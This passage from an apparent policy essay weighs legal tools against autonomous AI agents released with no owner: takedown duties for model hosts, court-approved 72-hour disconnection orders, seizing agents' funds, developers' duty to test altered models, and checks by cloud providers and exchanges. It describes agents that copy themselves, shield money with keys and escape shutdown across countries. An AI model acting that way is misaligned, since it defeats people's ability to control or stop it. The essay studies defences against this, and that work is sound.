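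**Hosting sites** could have a duty to remove dangerous models. Arbel and colleagues cite a version of OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss model on Hugging Face that community members had stripped of most of its guardrails. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a host that knows it is storing illegal content can become liable if it doesn't act quickly. But removing a model's refusals isn't generally illegal, so a takedown law would have to define which models hosts must remove.

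A ban on every altered model would remove many that researchers use. A narrower rule could cover models that regulators have found can sustain themselves, and packages advertised as unstoppable. The host would have to act on a notice, and the uploader could appeal. Determined users could still find another copy, so acting quickly would matter more than removing every copy.

### Powers to trace and stop an ownerless agent

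Authorities need some way to act when nobody takes responsibility for an agent. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, EU authorities can, in certain circumstances, ask online services and other third parties to restrict access to the interfaces through which people use an AI system. That would work only against agents that run on hosted models.

In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) borrow a remedy from maritime law. If a ship causes damage and its owner is out of reach, a court can arrest the ship and sell it to pay the victims. Leibo and colleagues suggest giving ownerless agents enough legal personhood for a court to seize their funds or "arrest" their software. This would help victims who cannot find a defendant.

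An autonomous agent is harder to seize than a ship, which can be in only one harbour, because the agent may have copies in several countries and protect its money with a cryptographic key that officials cannot extract. Giving the agent legal personhood may also be unnecessary, since American courts already hear forfeiture cases against property whose owner is absent.

China has a more general system for emergencies. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). Official guidelines for generative AI divide the work into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery, and recommend that companies offering AI services prepare for each. But a released agent running on its own weights may not be run by any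 such company. Zhang and colleagues mainly propose company safety policies for prevention and monitoring, so they leave open who should respond to an agent that nobody runs.

A workable power might let an authority order a cloud provider to disconnect a machine for 72 hours if there is good evidence that nobody can stop the agent on it. A judge would have to approve any extension. Disconnecting the machine would preserve evidence that deletion would destroy. It would also help establish whether the agent had an owner, because an owner would have a reason to ask for the machine back.

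Shavit and colleagues worry that officials could use shutdown powers to police harmless uses of AI, and that stopping an agent during an emergency could hurt people. A short time limit and a judge's approval address the first worry. To address the second, the authority should have to check what depends on the machine before shutting it down. But it could not wait long if the agent was copying itself. If the number of copies doubled every three days, one would become about 1,000 in a month.

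### Would a duty to foresee releasers end open publication?

Anyone can download a published model, retrain it and set it running, and the developer cannot know who will. If the developer were liable for what all of these people did, no insurer could price the risk. Universities and volunteers would stop publishing first because they have the least money, and capable models would remain with a few large companies. Courts might make this worse by deciding with hindsight that almost anything was foreseeable. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that California's attorney general already calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable".

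This is a strong objection to strict liability for publishers, but a weaker one to a duty of care. Blycha and colleagues explain that in negligence law the kind of harm must be foreseeable, not the exact way it happens. A developer would have to consider that somebody may try to release an autonomous AI, and would have to test an altered version of its model and act on the result. It would not have to predict which hobbyist will destroy which password. The law could protect developers who took these steps from later claims, and exempt models that are clearly no more useful to a releaser than those already public. The California case doesn't show that courts would go further, because the attorney general's claim is about OpenAI's own security practices, not strangers who altered a model.

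If testing shows that an altered model can keep itself running and nobody has a safeguard that survives retraining, a careful developer would have to withhold the weights. That might affect only a few models now, but most of the best ones within a few years. Supporters of the duty should admit that it would then end open publication at the frontier, at least for a time.

### What if the releaser ignores the law?

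A rule that deployers must keep an off-switch will not deter someone who is ready to release an agent. That person may be anonymous, have no money to lose, or believe that freeing the AI is a moral duty. More paperwork for deployers would then burden only businesses that had no intention of releasing an agent.

Duties on intermediaries address much of this problem because they do not depend on the releaser's cooperation. Money launderers ignore the law against money laundering, but their banks still have to check who they are and report suspicious payments. Similarly, a developer can withdraw a hosted model, a cloud provider can suspend a machine when nobody confirms control of it, and a cryptocurrency exchange can refuse to convert an unregistered agent's earnings. The releaser has to get past every intermediary the agent needs, and the agent has to keep getting past them after the releaser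 has gone.

Duties on deployers would still do some good, because many potential releasers are not determined criminals. The founder of a failing company might shut the agent down if the law clearly required it, and an employee who saw a colleague destroying passwords would have a rule to cite. A ban would also let the authorities act before anyone was hurt.

The objection holds for a releaser who runs published weights on their own hardware and doesn't need to buy or sell anything. Only the developer could have stopped that person, by not publishing the weights. Such an agent would have less computing power than one on rented machines, unless it could break into other people's computers. Releasers could also avoid the checks by using intermediaries in countries without these rules, so the largest cloud companies and exchanges would have to apply the same checks wherever they operate.

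### Who can act, and when

| Actor | What it knows | What it can stop, and when | Which proposal applies to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer that hosts the model | Requests, outputs and accounts, but seldom the purpose | Access to the model, for as long as the agent depends on it | Strict liability and insurance; agreed precautions |
| Developer that publishes weights | Its test results, including those for altered versions | Publication, before it happens | A duty to test and, if necessary, withhold |
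| Modifier | Its own changes | The sharing of the altered model, before upload | Agreed precautions; takedown of its upload |
| Business that deploys an agent | The task, the tools and who holds the passwords | The agent, until the business gives up control | Duties that grow with autonomy; registration; a bond |
| Model host | Files, descriptions and notices from others | Further downloads, once it learns of the danger | Takedown duty |
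| Cloud provider | Who pays, and how the machines behave | Its own machines, before or after a release | Customer checks; emergency orders |
| Payment company or exchange | Accounts and transfers | Payments through its service, before or after a release | Checks on registration; orders to freeze funds |
| Public authority | What others report | Machines and funds within its legal powers, after someone raises the alarm | Emergency powers |
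| Releaser | The whole plan | The release, until it happens | Registration and criminal penalties, if anyone can identify them |
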